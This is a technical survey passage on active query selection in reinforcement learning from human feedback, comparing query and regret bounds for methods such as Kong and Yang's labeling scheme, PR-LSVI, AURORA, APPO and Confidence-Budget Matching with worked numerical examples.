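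Suppose the robot has four kinds of food, and knowing the value of one doesn't help predict the value of another. After n questions about pears, two plausible models can differ by at most β/√n on pears, so the learner always asks next about the food it has asked about least. If the models score food by sweetness and crunchiness, questions about pears also narrow the disagreement about apples, and the learner asks about corn sooner. The learner can pick the same pair repeatedly, although the proof treats every answer as independent.

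Once it has the labels, the learner plans with the estimated transitions and the learned reward. It computes one policy for each stage of the exploration data and returns one of them at random, because the proof bounds their average shortfall.

### Two bounds that respond to different things

With probability at least 1 − δ, the resulting policy is ε-optimal, and the total number of queries is at most of order

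H · dim(F)² / Δ²

up to logarithms. In an environment with finitely many states, the number of episodes is of order H⁴SA/ε² + H³S²A/ε. The table works this out for 100 states, four actions, H = 10 and dim(F) = 10, with constants and logarithms omitted. Returns range from 0 to 10, so ε = 0.1 is 1% of the maximum.

| ε | Episodes | Queries at Δ = 0.3 | Queries at Δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 billion | 11,000 | 400,000 |
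| 0.05 | 2.4 billion | 11,000 | 400,000 |
| 0.01 | 44 billion | 11,000 | 400,000 |

These figures show how the bounds scale but can't be used as query budgets, because the full expression also includes an unspecified constant, a term for δ, and the squared logarithm of dim(F), which alone is about 5 here.

Kong and Yang's abstract gives the query bound as H·dim(F)², omitting the margin Δ. They treat Δ as a constant because they consider a teacher who gives near-random answers useless. But for a hard task, the best available teacher may be right only 55% of the time, and the bound for that teacher is 36 times the bound for one who is right 80% of the time.

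They also describe the query bound as independent of the complexity of the environment. This is true of the formula, but if the teacher model uses the same d features as the transition model, dim(F) is of order d, so a more complex environment still leads to more queries. The saving is largest when the reward is much simpler than the dynamics, as with four kinds of food on a large, slippery map. If the reward for a pair is the same at every step, the learner may save more queries by merging the H pools and building a single list. This removes the factor H and, in the finite-state case, reduces 11,000 queries to about 1,100.

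### Why every label in the pool comes out right

With high probability, the least-squares fit and the true teacher model f\* differ by at most β on the list, measured by the square root of the summed squared differences. Both are then among the models the learner compares to compute the disagreement, so they differ by at most b(z) at any pair z. If b(z) is at most Δ/2, the fit is within Δ/2 of f\*(z), and rounding adds at most another Δ/2. Since f\*(z) is more than Δ away from one half, the rounded model is on the same side of one half as f\*, and the label is correct.

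We still need to show that N picks bring the disagreement below Δ/2 everywhere in the pool. Each new pair on the list adds a constraint on f and f′, so disagreement never increases. The learner always picks the pair with the highest disagreement, so once it picks a pair whose disagreement is at most Δ/2, every pair in the pool stays at or below Δ/2 from then on.

The eluder dimension limits how long this can take. Suppose that L picks had disagreement above some value t. Go through them in order and sort them into groups, putting each pick in the first group whose members leave its value unsettled at tolerance t. No group can have more members than the eluder dimension, dim_E. If L is large, some pick must therefore already be settled by about L/dim_E separate groups. But the learner chose this pick because two plausible models differed by more than t there. Those models must also differ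 by more than t on each of the groups that settle it, so their summed squared difference on the list exceeds t² · (L/dim_E − 1). That sum cannot exceed β², and therefore

L ≤ (β²/t² + 1) · dim_E.

The k-th largest disagreement among the picks is thus at most about β√(dim_E/k). The disagreements over N picks then sum to at most about 2β√(dim_E · N), which is of order dim(F)·√N because β² is of order dim(F). Their average is therefore of order dim(F)/√N. The disagreement at the last pick is no larger than this average, so it falls below Δ/2 once N is of order dim(F)²/Δ².

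This argument does not depend on the size of the pool, so the same N labels are enough for a pool of a thousand pairs or a billion, provided that the class F contains the true teacher model.

The learned reward also has to work for pairs outside the pool. With finitely many states, a pair is outside the pool only if the agent has never tried it. The planner gives such a pair the highest possible value regardless of its label. A policy that heads for untried pairs loses return, but the exploration bonuses already account for that loss.

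### Environments with too many states to count

When there are too many states to visit them all, the learner must generalize to state-action pairs it has not seen. Kong and Yang handle this case for linear environments, where the probability of each next state is a linear function of d known features of the current state-action pair. They also assume that the features and the weights connecting them to the next state are non-negative.

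The extra assumption is that each state-action pair leads at random to one of d hidden states, which alone determines the distribution of the next visible state. Every visit to a hidden state therefore gives a fresh random sample of what follows it, regardless of the policy that led there. A learned reward that is right on m such samples is probably wrong on only a fraction of order dim(F)/m of what follows that hidden state. Every policy passes through the same d hidden states, so a policy cannot be steered toward the places where the learned reward is wrong.

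To make the samples representative of all actions, the learner replaces the agent's action with a random one before choosing queries, so the teacher may have to judge an action that nobody has tried in that state. The method needs on the order of A²d⁵dim(F)³H⁴/ε² episodes. With four actions, ten features, dim(F) = 10, H = 10 and ε = 0.1, this is over 10¹⁵ episodes, again ignoring constants, while the query bound remains at 11,000. The linear theorem is therefore evidence that the number of queries can be bounded separately from the number of steps, but its bound on steps is unrealistically large.

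### Why accuracy drops out, and when it comes back

A smaller ε requires better estimates of the transitions, so the agent explores longer and the pool grows. The same N labels are still enough, because N does not depend on the size of the pool and a correct good/bad label cannot be made more accurate.

With finitely many states, yes/no rewards and a fixed margin are enough to make the number of queries independent of ε, even if the learner simply asks about every pair until each label is reliable. Selecting queries makes their number grow with dim(F)² instead of with the number of pairs, which matters most when the pool is very large.

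ε returns if the reward can take any value instead of a fixed set of grades, or if some pairs have a probability close to one half. For the second case, where a policy meets a pair within t of one half with probability below c·t^q, Kong and Yang run the same algorithm with the margin set to (cK)^(−1/q), so that a policy meets a pair inside this margin less than once in K episodes on average, at any given step. Only a logarithmic number of pairs in the pool are then too close to call, and the learner labels the rest correctly.

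The query bound becomes H·dim(F)²·(cK)^(2/q). At q = 1 it grows with K², while the number of environment steps is only HK. For small ε the bound is larger than the number of steps, so it no longer implies that the teacher answers fewer reward queries than in ordinary reinforcement learning. A method with a better bound may exist, but the guarantee of few queries depends on the hard margin.

*Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) separates queries from samples in another way, for a teacher who compares trajectories. It places an interface between the teacher and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. When the algorithm needs a trajectory's reward, the interface supplies it without a query if all plausible reward functions roughly agree on it. Otherwise, the interface asks the teacher to compare the trajectory with a fixed reference trajectory. The number of queries does not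 grow with the number of samples the algorithm uses, so the agent can receive rewards while it explores and still save most of the teacher's time.

### Asking about every pair instead

Suppose the pool contains M different pairs at each step, and the learner simply asks about each of them n times and takes the majority answer. For all HM labels to be right with probability at least 1 − δ, each can fail with probability at most δ/(HM). By Hoeffding's inequality, it is enough to ask

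H · M · ln(HM/δ) / (2Δ²)

queries in total. Setting this against H·dim(F)²/Δ², the simple plan is cheaper when

M · ln(HM/δ) / 2 < dim(F)².

The margin cancels because both plans need the same factor of 1/Δ² to handle noise. With 100 states and four actions, M is at most 400. For H = 10 and δ = 5%, the left side is about 2,260, so the simple plan needs fewer queries if dim(F) is above 48. Including the constants omitted from Kong and Yang's bound would lower this threshold.

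At dim(F) = 10 and Δ = 0.3, the simple plan of asking about everything takes 63 answers for each of 4,000 labels, about 252,000 in total, compared with 11,000 for the selected list. If every pair has its own unrelated value, however, dim(F) is about 400 and the query bound rises to nearly 18 million, about 70 times as many queries as the simple plan takes.

This loss comes from the tolerance β. The total squared error of a fit grows with the number of unknown values, so β² does too. When the learner computes the disagreement at one pair, it allows for the whole error being at that pair. With 400 unrelated pairs, the number of queries it makes about each pair is therefore proportional to 400, even though the other 399 are irrelevant to the answer. A majority vote checks each pair separately, so the number of queries per pair grows only logarithmically with the number of pairs.

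The comparison changes when states rarely repeat, as when each state is a camera image. Nearly every pair in the pool is then new, so M is close to K, and the number of queries the simple plan needs grows at least as fast as 1/ε². Someone choosing between the two plans needs to know how many distinct pairs there are and how many features the teacher's judgment depends on.

### The simulation

Kong and Yang tested the method on small random environments with two steps per episode, 20 states, ten actions at the first step and three at the second. The simulated teacher followed a linear model with five features. For comparison, a passive learner drew its queries uniformly at random from the same pool. With Δ = 0.05, the active learner came within 0.02 of the best return after about 70 queries, and the passive learner after about 200. The active learner needed about 150 queries to come within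 0.01. The results are averages over 100 trials.

Ignoring constants, the bound for this setting is 2 × 25/0.0025 = 20,000 queries, over 130 times as many as the active learner needed. One reason for the gap is that Δ is the margin of the hardest pair. States that violated this margin were removed, so most of the remaining pairs probably had wider margins. Another reason is that the theorem requires every label in the pool to be right with high probability, whereas the simulation measured the policy's average loss, and a few wrong labels in unimportant places hardly affect that average.

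The simulation is less informative about the gap between queries and steps. Kong and Yang fixed the exploration phase at 2,000 steps in advance, so the ratio of 2,000 steps to 150 queries partly reflects their choice. Every episode also starts in the same state, so at most 10 pairs can occur at the first step and 60 at the second. With 150 queries, the learner could have asked about each of these 70 pairs twice. The experiment shows that choosing pairs by disagreement beats choosing them at random by a factor of about three, but it doesn't test the method on a pool far larger than the list. Kong and Yang also didn't test the method with human teachers or compare it with other active selection rules.

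### Several tasks, existing data and an unknown margin

Because exploration does not use the reward, one set of exploration data can serve several tasks, such as the different jobs a robot will do in the same building. The learner repeats the labeling phase for each task, so 20 tasks at 11,000 queries each take 220,000 queries. The number of episodes grows only by a factor polynomial in the logarithm of the number of tasks, since the agent needs a smaller chance of failure on each one.

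The method also works in the offline setting, where somebody else has collected the data and the agent cannot explore at all. The selection of queries and the query bound stay the same. The planner, however, becomes pessimistic and subtracts a penalty for pairs that are rare in the data, since it cannot go back and check them. The return it loses is at most

2H · √(S · log(SAHK/δ))

times the sum, over the steps of an average episode of the best policy, of 1/√(m + 1), where m is the number of times the data contain the pair visited at that step. The data therefore need to cover only what the best policy does. If it passes through a pair that the data never show, the bound can exceed the largest possible return, and no number of reward queries will fix that. *Which Rewards Matter?* (2025) and *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) also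 start from a fixed dataset and a limited number of labels, and study other ways of choosing them.

When the learner has to find Δ by halving its guess, its check on the fitted probabilities is safe even if the guess is too high. Under a guess Δ′, the list is long enough to bring the fit within Δ′/2 of the truth throughout the pool, whatever the true margin is. A fitted value more than Δ′/2 from one half must then be on the correct side. (The pseudocode in the paper has this inequality the wrong way round, but the accompanying text makes the intention clear.)

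The repeated attempts add less than the logarithmic factor that Kong and Yang allow for them. Each halving of the guess quadruples the length of the list, so the last attempt uses about three quarters of the total queries. The last guess is also at least half the true margin, so all the attempts together use at most 16/3 times as many queries as a single run with the correct Δ, ignoring the slightly stricter failure probability for each attempt. In the example with Δ = 0.05, the guesses go down to 1/32 and use up to about 1.36 million queries, compared with 400,000 for a single run. The teacher also has to answer up to five batches instead of one.

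### Whether the square is necessary

The proof gives the product of the eluder dimension and β², where β² comes from the logarithm of the covering number. Kong and Yang replace both factors by the larger of the two, which is why the theorem has a square. Their scaled dimensions are limits as the tolerance goes to zero. For a finite list of candidates both limits are zero, so the theorem's formula makes no sense and one has to use the product.

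Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues (2023), in *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression*, obtain the same product for a related problem. Their learner sees inputs one at a time, predicts the correct label for each, and queries an expert only when the models that still fit the data leave the prediction in doubt. With a hard margin and a finite class, the number of queries is at most of order

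eluder dimension × log(number of functions) / margin²

up to further logarithms. For linear models with d parameters, both factors are of order d, so the square remains. Their lower bound is only of order the star number divided by the squared margin. For many common classes, the star number is of the same order as the eluder dimension, which leaves a gap of one logarithm of the class size, or a factor of about d for linear models. If the inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution, Sekhari and colleagues can replace the eluder dimension with the disagreement coefficient, which is never larger. It measures how often functions close to the true one can still differ noticeably from it.

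Research on comparisons has not removed the d² factor either. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (2024) removes a factor of A³ from an earlier bound, but its own bound still grows with d² divided by the square of the suboptimality gap.

For linear teacher models, though, a result that predates Kong and Yang's paper shows how to avoid the square. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Level Set Estimation* (Mason, Camilleri and colleagues, 2021) studies how to use noisy measurements to find all points in a set where an unknown function exceeds a threshold, such as the parts of a channel that are at least 20 meters deep. Deciding which pairs in a pool have a "good" probability above one half is the same problem. For linear functions, the paper gives a lower bound on the number of measurements and an algorithm that matches it up to logarithms, including the logarithm of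 the pool size.

Their error formula for least squares leads to a simple bound. By a classical theorem of Kiefer and Wolfowitz, a learner can spread n queries over the pool so that the variance of the fitted probability is at most d/(4n) at every pair, apart from rounding to whole queries. Requiring the error to stay below Δ at all M pairs and all H steps gives a total of

H · d · ln(HM/δ) / (2Δ²)

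queries. This is the formula for asking about every pair, with the M pairs in front replaced by d. Since d need not exceed M, the plan costs essentially no more than exhaustive labeling, and it still sends all its queries in one batch.

For d = 10, H = 10, a million pairs per step, δ = 5% and Δ = 0.3, the bound is about 10,600 queries with the constant included. For d = 100 it is about 106,000, whereas H·dim(F)²/Δ² is 1.1 million even without constants. The bound still depends weakly on the accuracy ε, through the logarithm of the pool size. Halving ε quadruples the pool, which adds about 7% to the number of queries in this example.

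Mason and colleagues' full algorithm improves on this plan by adapting in rounds. It drops pairs that are clearly above or below the threshold and concentrates on the ones still in doubt. The number of queries then depends on each pair's own margin, so a single difficult pair no longer increases the number needed for all the easy ones.

For some classes, adapting to the answers saves far more queries. *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (Hanneke and Yang, 2014) combines asking about points on which the remaining candidates disagree with repeating each question to overcome noise. In the corridor of 999 squares, where every square beyond an unknown point is good, a learner can do this with a binary search that repeats each question. If the teacher is right 80% of the time, 52 answers at each of ten squares, or 520 in total, locate the edge with 99.9% probability. A learner that must choose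 all its questions in advance needs at least 13 answers on every square to be as reliable, or about 13,000 in total.

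## The trade-off between regret and the number of queries

Kong and Yang judge their agent only by its final policy, so it can perform badly while it explores. A robot that already delivers food to customers also needs low regret, so after each delivery it must decide whether to ask the teacher for a judgment. Rarely asking lets it repeat mistakes that an answer would have corrected, but always asking takes up the teacher's time with questions whose answers it could have guessed.

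Wu and Sun study this problem for a teacher who compares trajectories. Their agent runs two policies in each of T rounds, and both count towards regret whether or not it requests a comparison.

### Asking when sampled reward models disagree

Their main algorithm, PR-LSVI (preference-based and randomized least-squares value iteration), works in linear environments and assumes the reward is linear in the same d known features as the transitions. The features along a trajectory τ sum to a vector φ(τ), and the return of τ is the inner product of φ(τ) with an unknown parameter vector θ. An environment with S states and A actions is the special case with one feature per state-action pair, so d = SA.

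Each round has five steps:

1. The agent fits θ by maximum likelihood, which means that it picks the θ under which the teacher's answers so far were most probable. Under the Bradley-Terry model, standard optimization methods can do this quickly.
2. It adds Gaussian noise to the fitted θ. The noise is larger in directions that past comparisons have covered poorly.
3. It plans backward from the last step of the episode with the noisy reward. It estimates the value of the next state by least squares from past trajectories, and adds noise to these estimates too. Where the features are very unfamiliar, it uses the largest return still possible instead of the estimate.
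4. It runs the resulting policy for one episode, and the policy from the previous round for another.
5. It considers pairs of reward models drawn from the noise distribution in step 2, and computes how far they disagree, on average, about the difference in return between the two trajectories. If the average exceeds a threshold η, it asks the teacher to compare the trajectories.

The noise makes the agent explore. If the robot has asked often about pears and apples but never about corn, the noise hardly changes its values for the two fruits but can change its value for corn a lot. In some rounds corn looks excellent, so the robot goes to get some.

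Many algorithms instead encourage exploration with a bonus for uncertainty. With comparisons, however, the uncertainty is about whole trajectories, and the agent can't split it into the per-step bonuses that backward planning requires. Earlier algorithms therefore searched over policies directly or kept a list of every policy that might still be optimal, which can be exponentially long even with finitely many states. A noisy θ still assigns a reward to each state-action pair, so PR-LSVI can plan backward as usual, in polynomial time.

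Comparing the current policy with the previous one is meant to keep the comparisons informative. Christiano and colleagues drew both trajectories from the same policy. As training makes that policy more predictable, the two trajectories become more alike and comparing them reveals less. Using the previous policy also simplifies the proof, because that policy doesn't depend on the current round's noise. The previous policy's regret over the whole run is essentially the current policy's regret shifted by one round, so including it only doubles the total.

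For Gaussian noise, the average disagreement in step 5 has a simple formula. Let x = φ(τ₀) − φ(τ₁), and let Σ be the identity matrix plus the sum of xxᵀ over all pairs the agent has asked about. If σ is the scale of the noise, the average disagreement is

(2σ/√π) · √(xᵀΣ⁻¹x).

Suppose x has length 1 and all n of the agent's queries so far were about pairs with this same x. The disagreement is then 1.13σ/√(n + 1). With σ = 1, it falls to 0.1 after 127 queries and to 0.05 after 509. The teacher's answers don't appear in the formula. They affect which trajectories the agent produces, but not how uncertain it is about a given pair.

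### What lower regret costs

Wu and Sun prove that, with high probability and up to logarithms, the regret of PR-LSVI is at most of order

ηT√d + √T · d³H^(5/2)γ + d^(17/2)H^(11/2)γ³

and the number of queries is at most of order

d⁴γ⁴/η².

Here γ² = κ + B², where B is an upper bound on the length of θ and κ is a constant measuring how flat the teacher's preference curve can get. The term ηT√d comes from skipped queries. When the agent skips one, it may be wrong about the two trajectories by an amount of order η, and it can make an error of this size in every round.

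To see the trade-off, set η = T^(−β) for some β between 0 and 1/2 and ignore everything except T. Regret is then of order T^(1−β) and the number of queries of order T^(2β). For T = 10,000:

| β | Threshold η | Order of regret | Order of queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10,000 | 1 |
| 1/8 | 0.32 | 3,200 | 10 |
| 1/4 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 3/8 | 0.03 | 320 | 1,000 |
| 1/2 | 0.01 | 100 | 10,000 |

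Along this curve, halving the regret quadruples the number of queries. At β = 1/2 the agent may have to ask in every round, and the √T term in the regret bound prevents any further improvement.

An average loss per round of order η requires about 1/η² queries. Kong and Yang avoid this dependence on accuracy by using good/bad labels and assuming a fixed noise margin. PR-LSVI assumes no such margin, since two trajectories can have almost equal returns.

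### Why no algorithm beats the curve

*Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) proves that these exponents are the best possible. If an algorithm's worst-case regret is of order T^(1−β), it makes at least on the order of T^(2β) queries on some problem. The paper also cites a standard result that every algorithm has regret of order √T or more on some problem, which is why the curve ends at β = 1/2.

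The proof needs only a single state and a teacher who rates actions 0 or 1, as in the earlier example with two actions. A familiar action has an average rating of 0.5, and a new one has an average of either 0.5 − g or 0.5 + g. The agent's regret is about gT/2 or more if it plays the new action in more than half the rounds when that action is worse, or in at most half when it is better. To avoid both outcomes, the agent needs ratings of the new action.

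Let n be the average number of queries about the new action when it is worse, and let K be the Kullback-Leibler divergence between one rating in the two cases, which is about 8g² for small g. By the Bretagnolle-Huber inequality, a standard result, the probabilities of the two mistakes add up to at least ½exp(−nK). If the regret is at most R in both cases, these probabilities can add up to at most 4R/(gT). Therefore

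n ≥ ln(gT/(8R)) / K.

If T = 1,000,000 and g = 0.1, an agent needs at least 11 queries on average to keep its regret below 5,000 in both cases. If g = 0.01, it needs at least 1,145 to keep its regret below 500. The regret limit is ten times lower and the minimum number of queries is about a hundred times higher, as on Wu and Sun's curve.

The lower bound also holds for comparisons, because a comparison algorithm can be used to solve the rating problem. The procedure plays both actions the algorithm proposes and reports the one with the higher rating as the winner, breaking ties at random. If the comparison algorithm needed too few queries, this procedure would need fewer ratings than the bound requires. The bound also applies to the setting of Wu and Sun, which includes one-step problems as a special case.

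### The constants that the curve leaves out

The lower bound shows that PR-LSVI's dependence on T is optimal, but it doesn't show this for d, H or κ, which can matter more than T. For a Bradley-Terry teacher, κ rises from about 5 to about 22,000 when the largest difference in return goes from 1 to 10. With the smallest B that allows these differences, the factor γ⁴ in the query bound rises from 37 to about 490 million.

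Such a teacher picks the worse trajectory about once in 8,100 comparisons when the returns differ by 9, and about once in 22,000 when they differ by 10. The learner needs tens of thousands of answers to tell these two differences apart. If the two policies usually earn similar returns, most comparisons fall on the steep part of the curve, where learning is much faster. The bound doesn't reflect this because it uses the smallest slope anywhere. Dividing every reward by ten would bring κ back to about 5, but the new rewards would describe a less consistent teacher.

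Even with κ near 5, the bounds are far too large to be useful when T is 10,000 or less. For d = 10 and η = 0.1, the query bound is 37 million, which is 3,700 times the number of rounds at T = 10,000. With H = 10, the last term of the regret bound alone is about 1.5 × 10¹⁵.

Some of this excess comes from the proof. The determinant argument that bounds the eluder dimension of linear functions can also bound the number of queries directly. Applied to Σ, it shows that at most on the order of d/c² queries can have xᵀΣ⁻¹x above c², up to logarithmic factors. Wu and Sun set the noise scale σ to about γ√d, so the asking rule corresponds to a c² of order η²/(γ²d), and the bound is of order d²γ²/η². In the example, this is about 61,000 queries instead of 37 million. That is still more than the number of rounds, but the bound falls below T much sooner as T grows.

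### Thompson sampling for nonlinear rewards

For nonlinear rewards and transitions, Wu and Sun give a second algorithm, PbTS (preference-based Thompson sampling). In Thompson sampling, an agent draws one model at random from its current beliefs and acts as if it were true. PbTS keeps one probability distribution over transition models and another over reward functions. In each round it draws one of each, computes the best policy for that pair, and runs it alongside the previous round's policy. It requests a comparison if the difference in return varies by more than η, on average, between two reward functions drawn from its current distribution.

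The regret is again of order ηT plus terms that grow with √T. For queries there are two bounds, and the smaller one applies. Keeping only T and the eluder dimension, they are

T^(2β) · dim₂ and T^(β+1/2) · dim₁,

where dim₂ is the usual eluder dimension and dim₁ is the ℓ₁ version, which is never larger. Both dimensions describe differences in return between two trajectories, since comparisons reveal nothing else about the reward. At T = 10,000 and β = 1/4, the bounds are 100 · dim₂ and 1,000 · dim₁, so the second is smaller only if dim₁ is less than a tenth of dim₂. Wu and Sun leave open whether an algorithm can combine the better exponent with the smaller dimension. The constant κ appears here too, squared in the first bound.

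PbTS has a weaker guarantee than PR-LSVI. It assumes that the true reward and transitions come from a known prior and bounds regret and queries only on average over that prior, so it may do badly on a particular problem that the prior makes unlikely. The posterior distributions are also difficult to compute exactly for large models. Wu and Sun suggest bootstrapping, or training several models on resampled data and treating them as draws from the posterior. Querying when these models disagree resembles the rule of Christiano and colleagues, except that the disagreement must exceed a threshold.

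### When the best action is clearly better

The problems used to prove the lower bound are hard because two actions are almost equally good, and the difference between them (the suboptimality gap) shrinks as T grows. In a real task, this gap doesn't shrink just because the agent runs longer. If the best action is always better by at least a fixed amount g, the agent can eventually stop querying rewards.

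Sekhari and colleagues show this for contextual bandits, which are one-step problems where the agent's actions don't affect the next context. In each round, the agent sees a context, such as a customer's order, chooses two actions, and may ask which is better. Their algorithm, AURORA, keeps every preference function that still fits the answers well and finds the best action for the current context under each one. If the best action is the same under all of them, AURORA plays it without asking. Otherwise, it picks two of the actions these functions rank best and requests a comparison.

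Unlike PR-LSVI, AURORA can skip a question even if the size of the difference is still very uncertain. If the customer prefers pears under every remaining function, the strength of that preference doesn't matter.

The gap limits how often this dispute can arise. If a remaining function favors the wrong action, it must differ from the truth by at least g on the comparison between that action and the best one. By the same grouping argument that bounds the length of Kong and Yang's list, the learner can meet disagreements of size g only a limited number of times before the answers rule them out. Ignoring logarithms and the number of actions A, and writing dim for the eluder dimension, the bounds are

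regret: the smaller of √T and dim/g
queries: the smaller of T and dim²/g².

For dim = 10 and g = 0.1, these bounds give a regret of 100 and 10,000 queries, so the agent would query in at most 1% of a million rounds. If g is 0.01, the query bound rises to a million, which guarantees no saving over a million rounds. The factor 1/g² is unavoidable. For any fixed gap, Sekhari and colleagues prove that an algorithm whose regret grows more slowly than every power of T needs at least on the order of A/g² queries on some problem, once T is large enough.

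AURORA doesn't need g as an input. It starts by choosing at random among the disputed actions. If its running estimate of the regret passes a limit of order √T, it switches to a more cautious rule that plays an action less often the worse it looks. The switch keeps the regret at order √T even if there is no gap. The omitted factors of A are substantial, though. The query bound contains A³, partly because a randomly chosen pair of actions may not be the pair on which the functions disagree.

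Few tasks have a large gap in every context, so Sekhari and colleagues also give bounds for tasks with some close calls. For any cutoff u, the regret bound is roughly dim/u plus the number of rounds in which the gap is below u, and the query bound is roughly dim²/u² plus the square of that number. The algorithm doesn't depend on u, so the best cutoff applies automatically. A few close calls raise these bounds only slightly, but if they occur in a fixed fraction of rounds, the query bound may no longer guarantee any savings.

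Exact ties are the extreme case. If a customer likes pears and apples equally, some remaining functions will always favor pears and others apples, so AURORA keeps asking even though neither choice causes regret.

The same method extends to tasks with several steps if the teacher can compare actions in the middle of an episode. Sekhari and colleagues run a separate copy of AURORA for each of the H steps. The teacher prefers the action that would lead to a higher return if the teacher took over afterwards. Both bounds grow by a factor of H, with regret now measured against the teacher's own policy. The agent can do better than the teacher. For example, a teacher who habitually takes a long route may still recognize, when asked, that turning left now would be quicker, and the agent learns to turn left.

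### A threshold set from the gap

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, Ji, He and Gu use the gap differently. Their algorithm, APPO, assumes a linear reward and compares its uncertainty about that reward with a fixed threshold, as PR-LSVI does. In each context it draws one action at random as a baseline, then finds the action whose estimated advantage over the baseline, plus an allowance for uncertainty, is highest. If the uncertainty about this pair is below the threshold, APPO plays the pair without a query. Otherwise it replaces the second action with one drawn from its current policy, queries a comparison with the baseline, and updates the policy.

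When the agent doesn't ask, the threshold ensures that its optimistic estimates are too high by less than g. The chosen action looks at least as good as the best one, so it is worse by less than g, if at all. By definition, every suboptimal action is worse than the best by at least g, so the chosen action must be optimal. All the regret therefore comes from rounds with a query. There are at most on the order of d²/g² of these, and the total regret is of order d²/g. Neither bound grows with T, apart from logarithms. The bounds still hold when actions tie, because only gaps above zero count towards g, and the agent stops asking about a tied pair once it is certain enough.

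APPO must be given the gap g in advance. If the assumed gap is too large, the agent stops querying too early and may choose a slightly worse action indefinitely. If the assumed gap is half the true one, the query bound quadruples. Ji, He and Gu suggest trying several values, which takes rounds and queries. APPO's allowance for uncertainty grows in proportion to κ, so the full query bound also contains κ².

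Ji, He and Gu point out that their bounds avoid the powers of A in AURORA's, but the two papers define regret differently. Ji, He and Gu count only the optimistic action, on the grounds that a user who sees two responses will use the better one. If they also counted the baseline action, as Wu and Sun do, APPO's regret would grow in proportion to T, because its baseline is random and usually suboptimal. AURORA also allows an adversary to choose the contexts, whereas APPO assumes that they are independent draws from a fixed distribution. For their language-model experiments, Ji, He and Gu use a modified method that this theory doesn't cover.

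### A hard limit on queries

With a threshold, nobody knows in advance exactly how many queries the agent will make. Often, though, the number of queries is limited from the start, for example when a teacher can answer only so many questions a week. *Confidence-Budget Matching for Sequential Budgeted Learning* (Efroni, Merlis and colleagues, 2021) studies agents with such a limit. The limit, B(t), is the total number of queries the agent may have made by round t. It never decreases, and the agent can save unused queries for later. The teacher rates actions instead of comparing them.

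If all B queries are available from the start and there are A actions, every algorithm has an expected regret of at least T√(A/B)/140 on some problem, or T/140 if that is smaller. This bound holds even if the agent only has to respect the query limit on average. If B = T^(2β), the bound grows as T^(1−β) for a fixed number of actions, so ratings with a hard query limit have the same trade-off curve as comparisons without one.

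The simplest plan is to ask whenever the budget allows. When the budget runs out, the agent follows one of its past policies, chosen at random. This greedy plan works well if the contexts are independent draws from a fixed distribution and the budget schedule is fixed in advance. A good learning algorithm has a total regret of order √B over its first B queries, or 1/√B per round. A policy chosen at random from those rounds does equally well, on average, on new contexts from the same distribution. The regret over T rounds is therefore of order T/√B, which matches the lower bound. In problems without contexts, Efroni and colleagues prove that an agent with a fixed budget loses nothing by asking all its questions at the start.

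When the queries become available still matters. For T = 10,000 rounds, four actions and 1,000 queries in total, the part of the regret bound that depends on the budget is, without constants and logarithms:

| When the 1,000 queries become available | Order of regret |
|---|---|
| All at the start | 630 |
| 100 every 1,000 rounds | 1,000 |
| One every 10 rounds | 1,300 |
| All in the last 1,000 rounds | 9,000 |

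The greedy plan can fail badly when the context and the budget are linked. Suppose there are two contexts, and the budget grows by one query in a random half of the rounds. An adversary presents context 1 in those rounds and context 2 in all others. The greedy agent spends each query immediately, so it learns only about context 1. Efroni and colleagues show that its expected regret is at least T/4, even though it can query in about half the rounds. This can also happen without an adversary. If a robot serves a café every morning and a hospital every afternoon, and receives one new query each morning, the greedy plan uses every query at the café.

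### Confidence-Budget Matching

To prevent this, Efroni and colleagues propose a rule called Confidence-Budget Matching. The agent keeps a confidence interval for the value of each action and acts optimistically, choosing the action whose interval reaches highest. It asks for a rating only if the width of that action's interval is at least

α / √B(t),

where α depends on the problem and is of order √A, up to logarithms, for a bandit with A actions. An action's interval has a width of about 1/√n after n ratings. The agent therefore asks only if it has rated the action fewer than about B(t)/A times, which reserves an equal share of the budget for each action.

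The example with two contexts has two actions in each context, so the agent has four values to learn. After 1,000 rounds the budget is about 500 queries, or about 125 for each value, ignoring constants and logarithms. Once the agent has used the queries allotted to context 1, it stops asking there and saves the rest for context 2. Its regret is then of order √T instead of T/4.

The agent never exceeds its budget, even though the rule doesn't check how many queries remain. Each query requires a width of at least α/√B, so n queries have a total width of at least nα/√B. But widths shrink as ratings accumulate, and the total over n queries is at most about α√n. Both can be true only if n is at most B, with suitable constants. The regret bound follows from the same rule. An optimistic agent loses at most about the width of the interval in each round, and whenever it doesn't ask, this width is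 below α/√B(t). Adding these losses to the usual regret gives

√(AT) + √A · (1/√B(1) + … + 1/√B(T))

up to logarithms, even if an adversary sets the budget as the run goes on. The agent uses only the current budget. Since the bound matches the lower bound up to logarithms, knowing the future budget could not improve the worst case by more than that.

Efroni and colleagues apply the rule to reinforcement learning with finitely many states, where the agent can ask for the rewards of individual state-action pairs in the trajectory it has just completed. For long runs, one query per episode gives worst-case regret of order √(SAH³T), the same order as seeing the reward at each of the H steps. More reward labels can't lower this order because the agent must also learn the transitions, which alone can cause this much regret.

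If most rewards are zero, the agent needs even fewer queries. Let L be the number of state-action-step combinations with a nonzero reward. The agent needs only about one query every SAH/L episodes to keep the same order of regret. With 100 states, four actions, ten steps and 40 nonzero rewards, this is about one query every 100 episodes, while an ordinary agent would observe 1,000 rewards over those episodes. However, the agent needs an upper bound on L in advance, because its threshold for querying depends on that bound.

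## Choosing queries that separate candidate policies: Information Directed Reward Learning

Kong and Yang's selection rule aims for a reliable label on every pair in the pool. An agent that only needs a good policy can leave many of those rewards unknown, because knowing them wouldn't change what it does. Lindner and colleagues designed Information Directed Reward Learning (IDRL) to avoid querying them. It keeps a few policies that could still be optimal and picks queries that help decide between them.

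In the paper's food example, only two routes could be best. Both pass the cherry and neither reaches the pear. If one route also collects the apple and the other the corn, the robot can choose between them after two queries, about the apple and the corn. A method that tries to learn every reward equally well asks about all four foods.

### Learning the whole reward function

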